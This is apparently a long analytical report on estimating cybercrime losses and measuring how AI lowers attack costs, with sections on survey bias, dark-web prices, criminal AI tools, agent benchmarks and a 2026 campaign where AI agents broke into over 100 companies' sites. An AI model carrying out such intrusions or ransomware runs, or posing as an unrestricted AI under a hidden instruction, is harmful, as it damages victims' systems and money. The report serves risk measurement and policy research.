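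Police reports are the easiest figures to find but among the hardest to interpret. The FBI's IC3 recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate a world total by multiplying this by 3.8, because the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, and then by 10, because a former head of IC3 estimated that only 10% to 12% of victims complain. The result is about $630 billion. If victims reported 90% of their losses, the total would be $70 billion. The lower reporting rate is more plausible, but people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so the unreported losses may be smaller on average. Some of the reported money also comes back. In certain cases where criminals trick a company into sending a payment, an FBI team freezes or recovers about 70% of the money.

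### How one answer can distort a survey

Surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of people whether they were victims. But Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, found evidence that in most of these surveys a small minority of respondents, sometimes only one or two people, account for most of the estimated loss.

Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million adults. Nine say they lost $200 each, and one says $50,000. The average loss is $51.80 per person, which implies a national loss of $10.4 billion. Without the one large answer, the estimate would be $360 million. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been about $1.4 billion. Such errors tend to push the total up, because nobody can report a loss of less than zero.

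Some of the large answers are true, so throwing them out would not solve the problem. If one person in 10,000 loses $50,000, about nine out of ten surveys of this size will miss all of these people and underestimate the national loss by $1 billion. The rest will include at least one of them and greatly overestimate the loss. Surveys are better at estimating incidence, because each victim counts once no matter how much they say they lost.

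### GovAI's baseline

Published estimates of cybercrime's yearly damage range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Cybersecurity Ventures' *The Cascading Economic Ripple Effects of Cybercrime* (2026) discusses a widely repeated projection of $10.5 trillion for 2025. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, 20 of which they calculated themselves from other people's data. The estimates were based on victim surveys, complaints, cryptocurrency payments, scammers' earnings and economic models, except for several market figures published without explanation.

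The economic models gave some of the highest numbers. In 2018, the research organisation RAND published three, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what companies could lose if every attack succeeded, without accounting for the probability of an attack. The second also counts assets that hackers could not touch, such as a cornfield. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 unusually serious incidents and applies it to whole industries, which gives a total of about 22% of the world economy. Lukosiute and colleagues treat all three as estimates of what is exposed to attack, as RAND intended, and have very little confidence in them as measures of actual losses.

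Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It covers stolen or extorted money, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, harm to national security, and victims' suffering. They built it from three parts.

The first part is losses to individuals. It comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which Herley co-wrote nine years after his warning about surveys. Six kinds of crime cost the average adult $49 a year. Lukosiute and colleagues adjust for inflation, divide by the 30% of cybercrime against individuals that these six kinds represented, and scale up to all American adults and then to the world:

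$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The 30% figure is doubtful. The report also gives 14% for 2024, after years of growth in investment scams and other crimes that the survey did not ask about. With 14%, the result would be about $440 billion, and the overall total would rise to about $740 billion.

Outliers can also still distort the estimate. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 average loss, and it affected about 1% of respondents, or roughly 108 people. Before any weighting of the answers, one person who wrongly reported a $100,000 loss would raise the average by $10 and the global estimate by about $42 billion.

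For losses to businesses, the second part, Lukosiute and colleagues turned to a British government survey of 2,180 companies. In it, 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, 16% of those had suffered a harmful result, and the worst incident cost the affected companies an average of £8,260. That comes to about $726 per company, harmed or not. The next steps are to multiply by three to cover the year's other incidents, by the number of British employers, by 1.8 to include the public sector and by 32 to reach the world:

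$726 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

They round this to $200 billion. The factor of three is their own judgement. If only the worst incident cost anything, the estimate would be about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks on an average affected company cost as much as the worst, it would be $1.2 trillion. The survey's publisher cautions against extrapolating from the survey's cost figures. Fewer than 80 large companies supplied cost data, so including or missing one giant employer could shift the average.

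The third part is spending on defence. Three market research firms put worldwide spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at $155 billion, $193 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint. Some of that money pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes, so they count only the half they assume goes on defence, which is $100 billion.

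### Why a rise caused by AI would be hard to see

If the baseline is right, a 20% increase in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, which some AI companies use as a danger threshold in their safety policies. But Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such an increase directly in the damage data. Their confidence interval is $900 billion wide, most crimes go unreported, and the definitions of cybercrime and methods of measuring it keep changing.

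Repeating the same survey every year would help with some of this, because an error in scaling from America to the world would affect every year equally. But the results would still vary by chance. With about 108 victims of bank and card fraud in each survey, the number of victims could differ by about 27% between two surveys even if nothing had changed. Detecting a 20% rise in the number of victims four times out of five would take about 40,000 respondents in each survey. Detecting the same rise in losses would take even more, because the amounts victims lost vary much more.

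Even a clear rise would not show that AI had caused it, because criminals might have switched to more profitable scams for other reasons.

This makes the cost of misuse an attractive alternative. Researchers can measure it in a laboratory, repeat the measurement with each new model and detect a tenfold fall without knowing how many people were victims. But to validate it as a warning sign, they need the same damage data to show that harm rises after the cost falls. Those data would look much the same whether a tenfold fall in cost raised losses by 20% or not at all, so researchers could detect only a very strong effect.

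Narrower outcomes would make a better test. A bank that records every fraudulent payment could compare one kind of fraud before and after it became cheaper to commit, although the result might not hold for other crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of attack chains and gathering several signs of change for each, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in the workforce behind scams. A standing panel of experts would then judge how much AI had increased the harm. But the panel would also consider tests of what AI models can do, and if those tests included cost estimates, its verdict could not be an independent check on whether cost predicts harm.

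## What can prices in criminal markets reveal?

Security companies collect criminals' advertisements from online forums and publish the average prices. Because criminals hide their costs, these prices are the easiest evidence to find about what attacks cost, but they are also easy to misread. One company's average asking price for access to a hacked corporate network rose about 40-fold between late 2024 and late 2025, while another's fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2026.

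The security company SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) lists asking prices for an unusually wide range of goods. SOCRadar compiled it from listings on forums, marketplaces and encrypted channels, largely for its annual reports of 2024 and 2025. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, by Herley and Florêncio, reprints a similar list of asking prices that the security company Symantec published in 2008.

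| Advertised item | 2008 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | $0.50 to $12 | $5 to $50 |
| Bank login | $10 to $1,000 | $200 to $500, more for a large balance |
| Full identity | $0.90 to $25 | $20 to $100 or more |
| Medical record | | $250 to $310 |
| Access to a company's network | | Hundreds of dollars to six figures |
| Denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic | | From $20 |
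| Phishing kit | | Under $500, or $120 to $350 a month for one that defeats two-factor login |
| Undisclosed software flaw | | $100 to more than $150,000 |

Stolen cards and identities did not get cheaper over those 18 years, at least on these lists. But the categories may not match exactly, and the ranges are so wide that a typical price could double or halve and still fall within them. SOCRadar does report a drop in the price of high-balance cards, from a peak of about $240 in 2020 and 2021 to between $110 and $120. The index has no entry for deepfake services.

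### What buyers paid

Records of completed sales are much rarer. In *Swiped*, Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues analysed a leaked database, covering January 2015 to January 2019, from a shop that sold stolen payment cards. They had good reason to believe it was genuine, because test purchases that investigators had made for banks appeared in the records and 96% of the shop's Bitcoin addresses appeared on the public blockchain.

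The shop listed more than 19 million cards and took in close to $104 million. It sold about 7.3 million of them, for an average of roughly $14 each. An earlier study had put prices in such shops at $20 to $30. That matched this shop's initial asking prices, but buyers often got a discount. And 60% of the cards never sold, although prices started at 21 cents. Multiplying the number of listings by $20 to $30 would therefore have overestimated the shop's income about four- or fivefold.

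The records also show that data suited to online fraud was in short supply, which could easily go unnoticed in a price list. Customers bought 83% of this data, but only 40% of the data copied from magnetic stripes, which criminals use to make counterfeit cards. The shop paid suppliers a higher commission for the online data and still could not get enough. Buyers of magnetic stripe data preferred cards from small and medium-sized banks, perhaps because they expected weaker fraud checks there. A card's price therefore depended partly on how well its bank protected it, which has little to do with the cost of stealing the number.

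### Access to hacked networks

Some criminals, known as initial access brokers, break into company networks and sell the access to others, such as gangs that encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom. The two conflicting averages at the start of this section both describe this trade.

The rising one comes from the security company Rapid7. Its *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price of $2,726 in the second half of 2024 and $113,275 in the second half of 2025. But the later average covers five forums instead of three, and one of the two added forums had by far the highest prices. If every advertisement named a price, that forum's average must have been around $260,000, and its advertisements made up more than 90% of the total asked across all five forums.

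Prices on the other forums moved in different directions. On one, the average rose sixfold even though the victims on offer had become smaller, while on another it halved. The average on the second added forum was almost $6,400, and a fifth forum had too few advertisements to analyse. Even the 2024 average was unrepresentative, because 39% of the offers that year were priced between $500 and $1,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* calls those offers "sales", but Rapid7 had counted advertisements.

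The falling average reported by The Record comes from the company Darkweb IQ, by way of a report by Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. A summary by the training organisation SANS gives about $671 for 2025 and describes it as the price at which access "was being offered", so this trend, like Rapid7's, is in asking prices. Rapid7's trend also depends so heavily on the choice of forums that it is weak evidence of a general rise.

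### Why a price is not a cost

When a sale goes through, the seller's cost was probably below the price and the buyer's expected gain above it, but the price alone doesn't show by how much. For stolen data, even the seller's cost is hard to define, because a single break-in can produce a million records and selling one more costs almost nothing. The buyer also has costs beyond the price, such as the cost of turning the goods into money.

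A change in price is ambiguous too. Suppose that criminals sell 1,000 phishing kits a month at $100 each. The price then drops to $60. In one version of events, AI has made the kits cheaper to produce, so sellers offer more of them at every price. In the other, email filters have improved and buyers want fewer kits at every price. With simple straight-line supply and demand curves, the results could be as follows:

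| | Price | Kits sold per month | Sellers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Cheaper production | $60 | 1,400 | $84,000 |
| Weaker demand | $60 | 600 | $36,000 |

The first change would probably mean more phishing and the second less. The price is $60 and income falls in both cases, so neither figure alone shows whether phishing rose or fell, but the number of kits sold does.

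Payments and asking prices give a rough estimate of how many network-access sales took place. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers, much the same as in previous years. Dividing payments by the average asking price gives about 10,000 purchases in 2023 and 21,000 in 2025. By this estimate, sales rose as the price fell, as would be expected if access had become cheaper to produce. Chainalysis also warned that AI and large collections of stolen logins were industrialising the trade.

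However, the estimate could easily be wrong, because it assumes that buyers paid the average asking price and counts only the brokers whose accounts Chainalysis had identified. Demand was also changing. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but only 28.8% of victims paid and total payments fell by 8%, to $820 million. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40%, which would make each break-in worth less to a gang. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

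Criminals' total spending on access may be a better warning sign than the price of access. According to BeInCrypto, Chainalysis found that payments to brokers who sell access tend to rise about 30 days before ransom payments do. A month could be enough time to alert likely victims, though not to change how a company releases its AI models.

### Adjusting for quality, as drug researchers do

Darkweb IQ attributes the falling price of access to an oversupply of "cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning access that buyers can do relatively little with. If access got worse as it got cheaper, the cost of a successful attack may hardly have changed. For example, if 60% of purchases at $1,400 led to a usable break-in but only 19% of purchases at $439 did (both rates are invented), each usable break-in would have cost about $2,300 in both years.

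Researchers who study illegal drugs face the same problem with purity. A $100 gram of cocaine that is 40% pure costs $250 per pure gram. If the purity doubles and a gram still sells for $100, the price per pure gram halves, but the street price shows no change. Buyers usually cannot test a drug before paying, so economists often adjust for the purity buyers could expect rather than the purity of the particular sample.

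Drug researchers also benefit from police laboratories' ability to measure purity. Many studies of the United States relied on STRIDE, a Drug Enforcement Administration database of drugs that agents had bought undercover or seized. Horowitz (2001) argued that these data were unsuitable for economic analysis. Agents buy drugs to build criminal cases, so their purchases are not a random sample of the market, and different agencies' records appeared to give different prices for the same city. Arkes, Pacula and colleagues (2008) disputed the finding about agencies and argued that the data were useful if carefully adjusted for purity, quantity and location, but they agreed that STRIDE was a convenience sample.

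Forum prices have the same weakness and usually lack the laboratory test. An analyst can at least follow the same forums over time, compare prices for access to companies of similar size, and report medians. Those adjustments would probably change Rapid7's 40-fold rise a great deal.

Even with better data, the link between prices and harm would remain uncertain. Purity-adjusted cocaine prices in the United States fell steeply in the second half of the 1980s. Over those years, household surveys recorded fewer users, but hospitals treated more cocaine emergencies.

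### Criminals who cheat each other

At worst, a buyer gets nothing at all. Herley and Florêncio studied the open chat channels where criminals traded in the 2000s, and began by asking why sellers wanted only 50 cents to $12 for cards with thousands of dollars available on them.

They answer that the channels were full of "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing, or sold the same card many times. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a basic arithmetic check that every real number passes. Some phishing kits secretly sent the stolen data to the kit's author. Buyers could not get refunds, and a seller with a bad reputation could switch to a new name.

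The economist George Akerlof had shown how this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market. Suppose that items vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1. The owner of an item of quality *q* will sell for anything above *q*, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*. But buyers cannot see it. At any price *p*, only owners of items worth less than *p* want to sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, and a buyer will pay at most

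1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

That is less than *p*, so nobody trades, even though every item would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Where trade does continue, the cheats act as a tax on it. In one of Herley and Florêncio's examples, a card sells for $3.50, a working card brings in $35 after banks have blocked most of the fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If *q* now stands for the share of cards that come from cheats,

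$35 × (1 − q) = 2 × $3.50

so *q* is 80%. Buyers pay for five cards to get one that works, and the cost of a working card is $17.50, not $3.50. If the share of cheats fell to 60%, that cost would halve to $8.75 without any change in the advertised price.

Organised gangs can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with people they trust. Herley and Florêncio therefore concluded that the open channels were the bottom tier of the criminal economy, full of newcomers and the people who cheat them, and that heavy advertising need not mean much trade. None of the studies they reviewed had documented a completed sale. Symantec had estimated the potential value of the cards on offer at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio estimated $82 million, assuming that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, and thought even that was high.

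The shop in *Swiped* shows that criminals can reduce cheating. It sold each card only once, and for most cards a buyer could pay 50 cents for a validity check and get an automatic refund if the card failed. About 68,000 customers bought from it. In 2018, the five biggest buyers of magnetic stripe data each spent more than $100,000, so not all its customers were naive beginners. Cheating makes advertised prices harder to interpret in some markets than in others, depending on the market's rules.

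### Criminal AI tools

The market for AI tools looks more like the old chat channels. In December 2026, several Russian outlets reported that sellers were passing off ordinary language models as hacking software. These reports are all based on one study, by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

Researchers found in the leaked source code of one such service that it ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, which answered questions using public articles about cybersecurity (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* ["Hackers fell for a scam too"]). The model had a hidden instruction to pose as an AI without restrictions. The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither function existed.

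Sellers of ordinary AI models disguised as hacking software were asking $60 to $700 for access. Ordinary subscriptions cost $20 to $50 a month, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), and anyone can download an open-weight model. The sellers' prices are therefore a poor measure of the cost of misuse. A skilled attacker can run an open-weight model and pay only for computing, while a beginner may pay $700 and still be unable to carry out an attack.

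More than 4,000 people registered for the service, but only about 200 paid. If each paying user paid once, at a price between $60 and $700, the service earned between $12,000 and $140,000. Counting every registered user as a customer would make the estimate about 20 times too high.

The number of advertisements calls for similar caution. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a talk by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon, whose team counted 38 posts about AI tools on criminal forums and channels in December and 1,486 in February. This rise in talk and advertising could include many offers that nobody took up. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes a seller who connected a long-established hacking tool to an AI model and marketed the result as new. Sophos had not verified what the tools in its survey could do.

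Not all of these products are fake. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) summarises research by the security company Trellix on the first half of 2026. One service gave new users 50 free queries and then charged from $8 a month, and another cost $100 a month. Trellix could not confirm all the sellers' claims about these two services, but it did confirm that a third was running. Free queries let buyers try the product before paying, much as free samples did on the old chat channels, but a beginner may not be able to tell working malicious code from code that only looks right.

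The cheapest offers are stolen accounts with ordinary AI companies. Kaiser found ChatGPT accounts offered from 10 cents. That price reflects how many accounts thieves have stolen and how soon they expect the company to close them. The price could fall to a cent without AI becoming cheaper to run or better at helping criminals.

Deepfake services are even harder to judge by price. One seller claims that its tool defeats identity checks 92% of the time, but by Herley and Florêncio's reasoning, buyers should ignore such figures. Kaiser adds that criminals are apparently looking for pirated copies of the tool. That is somewhat better evidence of demand than the seller's claim, but widespread free copies would push down the tool's price and recorded sales even as its use increased.

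### Undisclosed software flaws

A falling price might be a warning for most criminal goods. The price of a software flaw that its developer doesn't know about may rise because such flaws have become harder to find, which would be good news. Crowdfense, a company that buys flaws to resell, offered up to $3 million in 2019 for a way into an iPhone or an Android phone. In 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, and TechCrunch linked the rise to better security. These figures are offers, not completed sales, and competition among government customers could also have raised them.

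Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using such prices to measure security. He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. A company could estimate this by offering rewards:

- To find an upper limit for a rival's product, the company offers a reward for a working attack on it. If someone sells one for $10,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $10,000.
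- To find a lower limit for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one. If the reports stop while the reward stands at $50,000, nobody can apparently find another flaw for less than that.

Starting with a low reward and raising it gradually keeps the exercise affordable. Anyone who can find a flaw cheaply has a reason not to wait for a bigger reward, because someone else might report one first.

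The method measures completed sales, which are much better evidence than forum advertisements, but its results depend on who responds to the reward. Many researchers who would report a flaw to a company would refuse to sell it to a criminal at any price, so criminals may have to pay more than the upper limit suggests. The lower limit does not hold if the people who could find the next flaw never hear of the reward.

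The cost to break a system also has to be compared with the attacker's total gain from every theft the method allows. Schechter notes that a system costing $1,000 to break can safely protect $100 only if the attacker can't reuse the method for ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, examine thieves who use one flaw against many organisations that run the same software. If a flaw costs $100,000 and works on 1,000 victims, it adds only $100 to the cost of attacking each one.

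AI should lower the cost to break a system by making flaws cheaper to find. When Carlini and colleagues tested a model on browser extensions, it found serious flaws for $90 each, not counting other costs. By Schechter's reasoning, the weakest of those extensions were cheap to break, regardless of what criminal forums charged for flaws.

Published prices are poor evidence of whether AI has already changed the market. SOCRadar's range of $100 to more than $150,000, drawn from its annual reports, is too broad to show anything but an enormous shift. Much of the data also predates Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Sophos notes that Anthropic judged the model comparable to highly skilled human researchers at finding flaws and combining them into attacks.

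It is also unclear which way prices should move. Cheaper discovery increases the supply of flaws, which should push prices down. But developers can run the same searches and repair what they find, leaving only flaws that are hard to discover, which should cost more. Buyers may also pay less for any flaw that someone else's AI could find and report a week later. Prices would then fall because attackers had less time to use each flaw, and the drop could be mistaken for a sign of growing risk when it actually reflected better defence.

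## What does an attack cost when an AI agent carries it out?

Researchers can give an AI agent a hacking task in a laboratory and add up the fees for running the model. In recent tests, one attempt cost from 11 cents to about $147, depending on the task and the model. An investigation of real break-ins in October 2026 arrived at about $50 per successful break-in. Almost all of these figures cover only model fees, but a real attack involves a good deal of other work.

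Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, a laboratory that works with several AI developers, compared AI agents with people. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* that the agents completed hacking challenges that imitated real attacks for under $50 in model fees. Companies that pay human researchers to find such flaws would typically spend close to $100,000 on the same work. The agents solved nine out of ten challenges when they had a clear target. In more realistic conditions, they did worse and the costs doubled. Goldman does not name the models or say how much worse the agents did.

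The $50 pays only for computing, while the $100,000 pays for everything the human researchers do, probably including searches that find nothing. If an engineer on $100 an hour needed two days to set up the agents, their cost would rise from $50 to $1,650, and they would be about 60 times cheaper than the researchers rather than 2,000 times.

The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* is cheaper still, at about 70 cents for a complete run. In this 2025 test, open-source language models examined a victim's computer, picked out sensitive files, attacked them and wrote a ransom note. The test assumed the attacker already had access to the computer, and it left out negotiation and payment. At the average 2026 asking price of $439 for access to a company's network (see the previous section), access would make up more than 99% of the combined cost.

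### Price, tokens and success rate

The cost of an attempt depends on how many tokens the agent uses and what each token costs. The formula for cost per success therefore has three parts:

cost per success = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Tests on smart contracts provide numbers for all three. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, that can hold and pay out money automatically. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real thefts from such contracts and had agents try to repeat 200 of them on private copies of the blockchains. The score for each case is the agent's profit as a share of the original thief's, and it is capped at 100%. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7% and cost $2.39 per case.

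The table compares four of the ten models tested. The average price per token is the cost per case divided by the number of tokens. It is far below the usual list prices because agents mostly reread stored text, which is cheap. The cost of a full theft is the cost per case divided by the score. This is only an approximation because it treats the score as a success rate, and an agent can also steal only part of the money.

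| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.28 | $1.12 | $1.28 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per case | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 3.2 million |
| Cost per case | $0.34 | $2.39 | $3.51 | $0.37 |
| Score | 17.5% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 36.6% |
| Cost of a full theft | $1.94 | $5.47 | $9.39 | $1.01 |
| Score on the hardest cases | 0% | 33.2% | 13.0% | 25.8% |

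From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the average price per token rose fourfold and the number of tokens per case rose 1.75-fold, so each case cost seven times as much. The score rose only 2.5-fold, so a full theft became 2.8 times as expensive.

Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, scored almost the same. DeepSeek used 16% more tokens, but each token cost about an eleventh as much, so a full theft cost roughly a ninth as much.

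The number of tokens a model uses can matter just as much. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 11 million tokens per case, five times as many as GPT-5.5, and scored less than half as high. A full theft with Gemini cost about $74, 73 times as much as with DeepSeek. A laboratory that tested only Gemini would have greatly overestimated the cost to an attacker who could choose among models.

These three parts also have different limits. Raising an agent's success rate from 1% to 10% cuts the cost per success by 90%, but raising it from 90% to 100% cuts that cost by only 10%. Once a model nearly always succeeds at a task, any further large saving has to come from cheaper tokens or fewer of them.

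Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 would have taken $57.4 million across the 200 cases for about $478 in fees, while GPT-5.4 would have taken $25.3 million with almost the same average score. A few very large thefts can make up most of such a total, so it is a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. The original attacks are public, and models trained on descriptions of them may do worse on unfamiliar contracts.

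### Old abilities get cheaper while new ones stay expensive

The cost of a fixed task tends to fall because smaller models can now do what only large ones could do before, and competing companies offer similar ability for less. In an example from an earlier section, Carlini and colleagues' small model found secrets better than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

The cost of using the best model can rise over the same period. In the smart-contract test, the cost per case for OpenAI's models rose from 34 cents to $2.39. An analyst who tracked only that figure would have missed an increase in risk. GPT-5.2 earned nothing on the hardest cases, so its cost per success on them was infinite, while GPT-5.5 made those thefts possible for a few dollars. Scores on the hardest cases are less certain than the overall scores because those cases made up only about a ninth of the collection.

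Both trends appear in research on turning known software flaws into working attacks. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $147 per case for GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym, a collection of such tasks. The paper's own system coordinates several agents running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. This system cost $4.80 per case and solved 79 of the 225 tasks it was tested on.

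Wang and colleagues also report that the system produced 18.94 successful attacks per $1,000. This measure is $1,000 divided by the cost per success. A model that never succeeds scores zero instead of having an infinite cost, so researchers can average results across tasks.

The published numbers are inconsistent, however. At $4.80 per case, 225 tasks would cost $1,080, so 79 successes would come to about 73 per $1,000, or $14 each. The published rate of 18.94 successes per $1,000 means about $53 each. The two calculations must cover different runs or different costs, so a cautious estimate of the cost per success is between $14 and $53.

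Even the higher figure is well below GPT-5.6's $147 per case. At that price, $1,000 pays for fewer than seven attempts, so GPT-5.6 could not match 18.94 successes even if it solved every task. But the comparison would be unfair to GPT-5.6 if the 225 tasks were easier than the ones in its average.

The number of successful attacks per $1,000 can also mislead, because it counts easy and hard attacks equally. GPT-5.2 would carry out about 515 full smart-contract thefts for $1,000, and GPT-5.5 only 183. GPT-5.2 would therefore look almost three times as dangerous, even though it succeeded in none of the hardest cases. Reporting easy and hard tasks separately would avoid this.

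A better system around a model can lower the cost of an attack after the model's release. On Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, GLM-5.2 solved 33 with the standard setup, 35 with a common coding agent and 39 with Wang and colleagues' system. It solved the last problem when they raised the time limit from eight hours to ten. On ExploitGym, an ordinary coding agent with the same model solved 39 tasks from the full set. The new system solved about twice as many from only part of the set.

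This matters most for open-weight models, which their developers cannot withdraw. An attack that looks expensive just before release might become much cheaper once other people build a better system around the model.

### What laboratory costs leave out

Each laboratory test begins partway through an attack and stops before the attacker has any usable money.

| Test | What the agent started with | What counted as success |
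|---|---|---|
| Wiz and Irregular | A clear target | Solving a challenge |
| *Ransomware 3.0* | Access to the victim's computer | Completing the attack and the ransom note |
| Huang and colleagues | A contract known to be vulnerable, the type of flaw and its location | A share of the original thief's profit |
| Wang and colleagues, on ExploitGym | Proof that a flaw existed | A working attack on a test system |

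Finding a target may be the largest cost left out. Every contract in the smart-contract test had a flaw that someone had already used. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 had to find the flaws itself, which cost $1.30 per contract, and it scored 37.5%. If one contract in 1,000 had a usable flaw (an invented figure), searching would cost about $3,470 per flaw found, over 600 times the $5.47 for a full theft. The true cost would be higher because the agent would also report flaws that do not exist. A test that includes only vulnerable contracts cannot show how often that happens.

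Searching for flaws could still be profitable, since the median theft in the collection earned $49,000. The flaws that remain undiscovered are probably worth less, because thieves have had years to find the most valuable ones. A rival may also empty a contract first.

Model fees also exclude the cost of building the system and its failed versions. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* has twelve authors. If each had spent a month on it at the average American wage from the first section, their time would have cost about $66,000. That is $840 for each of the 79 successful attacks, or less than $7 each if someone used the system for 10,000 successful attacks. Criminals who download a free program avoid most of this expense.

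Supervision adds to the cost of every attempt, including the failures. At a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, half an hour of supervision costs $2.74. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that adds about $27 to the cost of each success. At the American wage, it adds about $173. Infrastructure and the safeguards on hosted models also add to the cost.

Most tests use targets that nobody is watching, whereas a company's security staff may notice an attack and stop it. The doubling of costs that Wiz and Irregular found may understate how much the cost of a successful attack rises. If the doubled figure is the cost of an attempt, and the success rate also falls from 90% to 45%, the cost per success quadruples.

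None of these tests includes the risk of arrest or the work of turning the result into money. The invented example in the first section put the risk of punishment at $50 per attack. If one attempt in ten succeeded, that would come to $500 per success, far more than the model fees in any of these tests.

Calculated fees may instead overstate what an attacker pays. Researchers usually use list prices, but many AI companies also sell subscriptions at a flat monthly rate. A heavy user can get much more computing for the same money through a subscription, because the company accepts a loss or lighter users cover the difference. If a $200 subscription provided what would cost $2,000 at list prices, an attacker who used all of it would pay a tenth of the calculated fee. A stolen account would cost even less. Usage limits would restrict how much an attacker could do at that rate, and the company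 could change its terms at any time, so the cost of an attack could jump without any change in what the model can do.

### The break-ins of October 2026

Evidence about real attacks comes from control panels that apparently malicious users left open to anyone on the internet. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge, found more than 20 such panels for Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Fourteen probably belonged to a single Chinese-speaking group, which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects. The group seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems so that it could make money from them later.

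*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, attributes the operation to one hacker. From September 25 to mid-October, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. The agents apparently ran on both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. NorForge estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

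Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives the two estimates behind the figure of $50. Each project cost about $5 on average, including those that failed or stopped early, and about 10% succeeded:

$5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

NorForge had no access to the agents' actual token counts, and different groups defined a completed job differently. If the true cost per project was between $2.50 and $10, and the true success rate between 5% and 15%, a break-in could have cost from $17 to $200. These ranges are illustrative, but they show how much the $50 figure depends on two rough estimates.

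The $5 per attempt is close to the costs measured in the laboratory, which were $2.39 per smart contract for GPT-5.5 and $4.80 per task for Wang and colleagues' system. The success rate was much lower, at 10% compared with 35% to 44% in the laboratory. These results suggest that laboratory tests may predict the cost of a real attempt fairly well but overestimate how often it succeeds. However, the tasks were so different that the similar costs could be a coincidence.

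The fees were also low compared with wages. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours. Even if all $5,000 had gone on the successes, that would be less than $2.20 an hour. A person on the Russian wage would have cost $126 for a single 23-hour success, before counting failures, though they might have worked faster or given up sooner on hopeless targets.

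Several costs are missing here too. One typical task listed sites already confirmed to be real shops with substantial traffic and working checkouts, so the group had done some selection in advance. Snorre thinks much of this preparation was automated, which would make it cheap but not free. The 14 panels also needed servers.

The value of the break-ins is unclear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and the equipment maker Deere had found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. If the hacker could sell access at the average asking price of $439, one sale for every eight break-ins would cover the model fees, but access to a minor support site might not sell at all. Another hacker whom NorForge observed did steal a large number of credit card details.

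NorForge's sample includes only people who left their control panels open. More careful attackers may spend more on preparation and security, and may also succeed more often. All the apparently malicious activity that Snorre saw seemed to be motivated by money.

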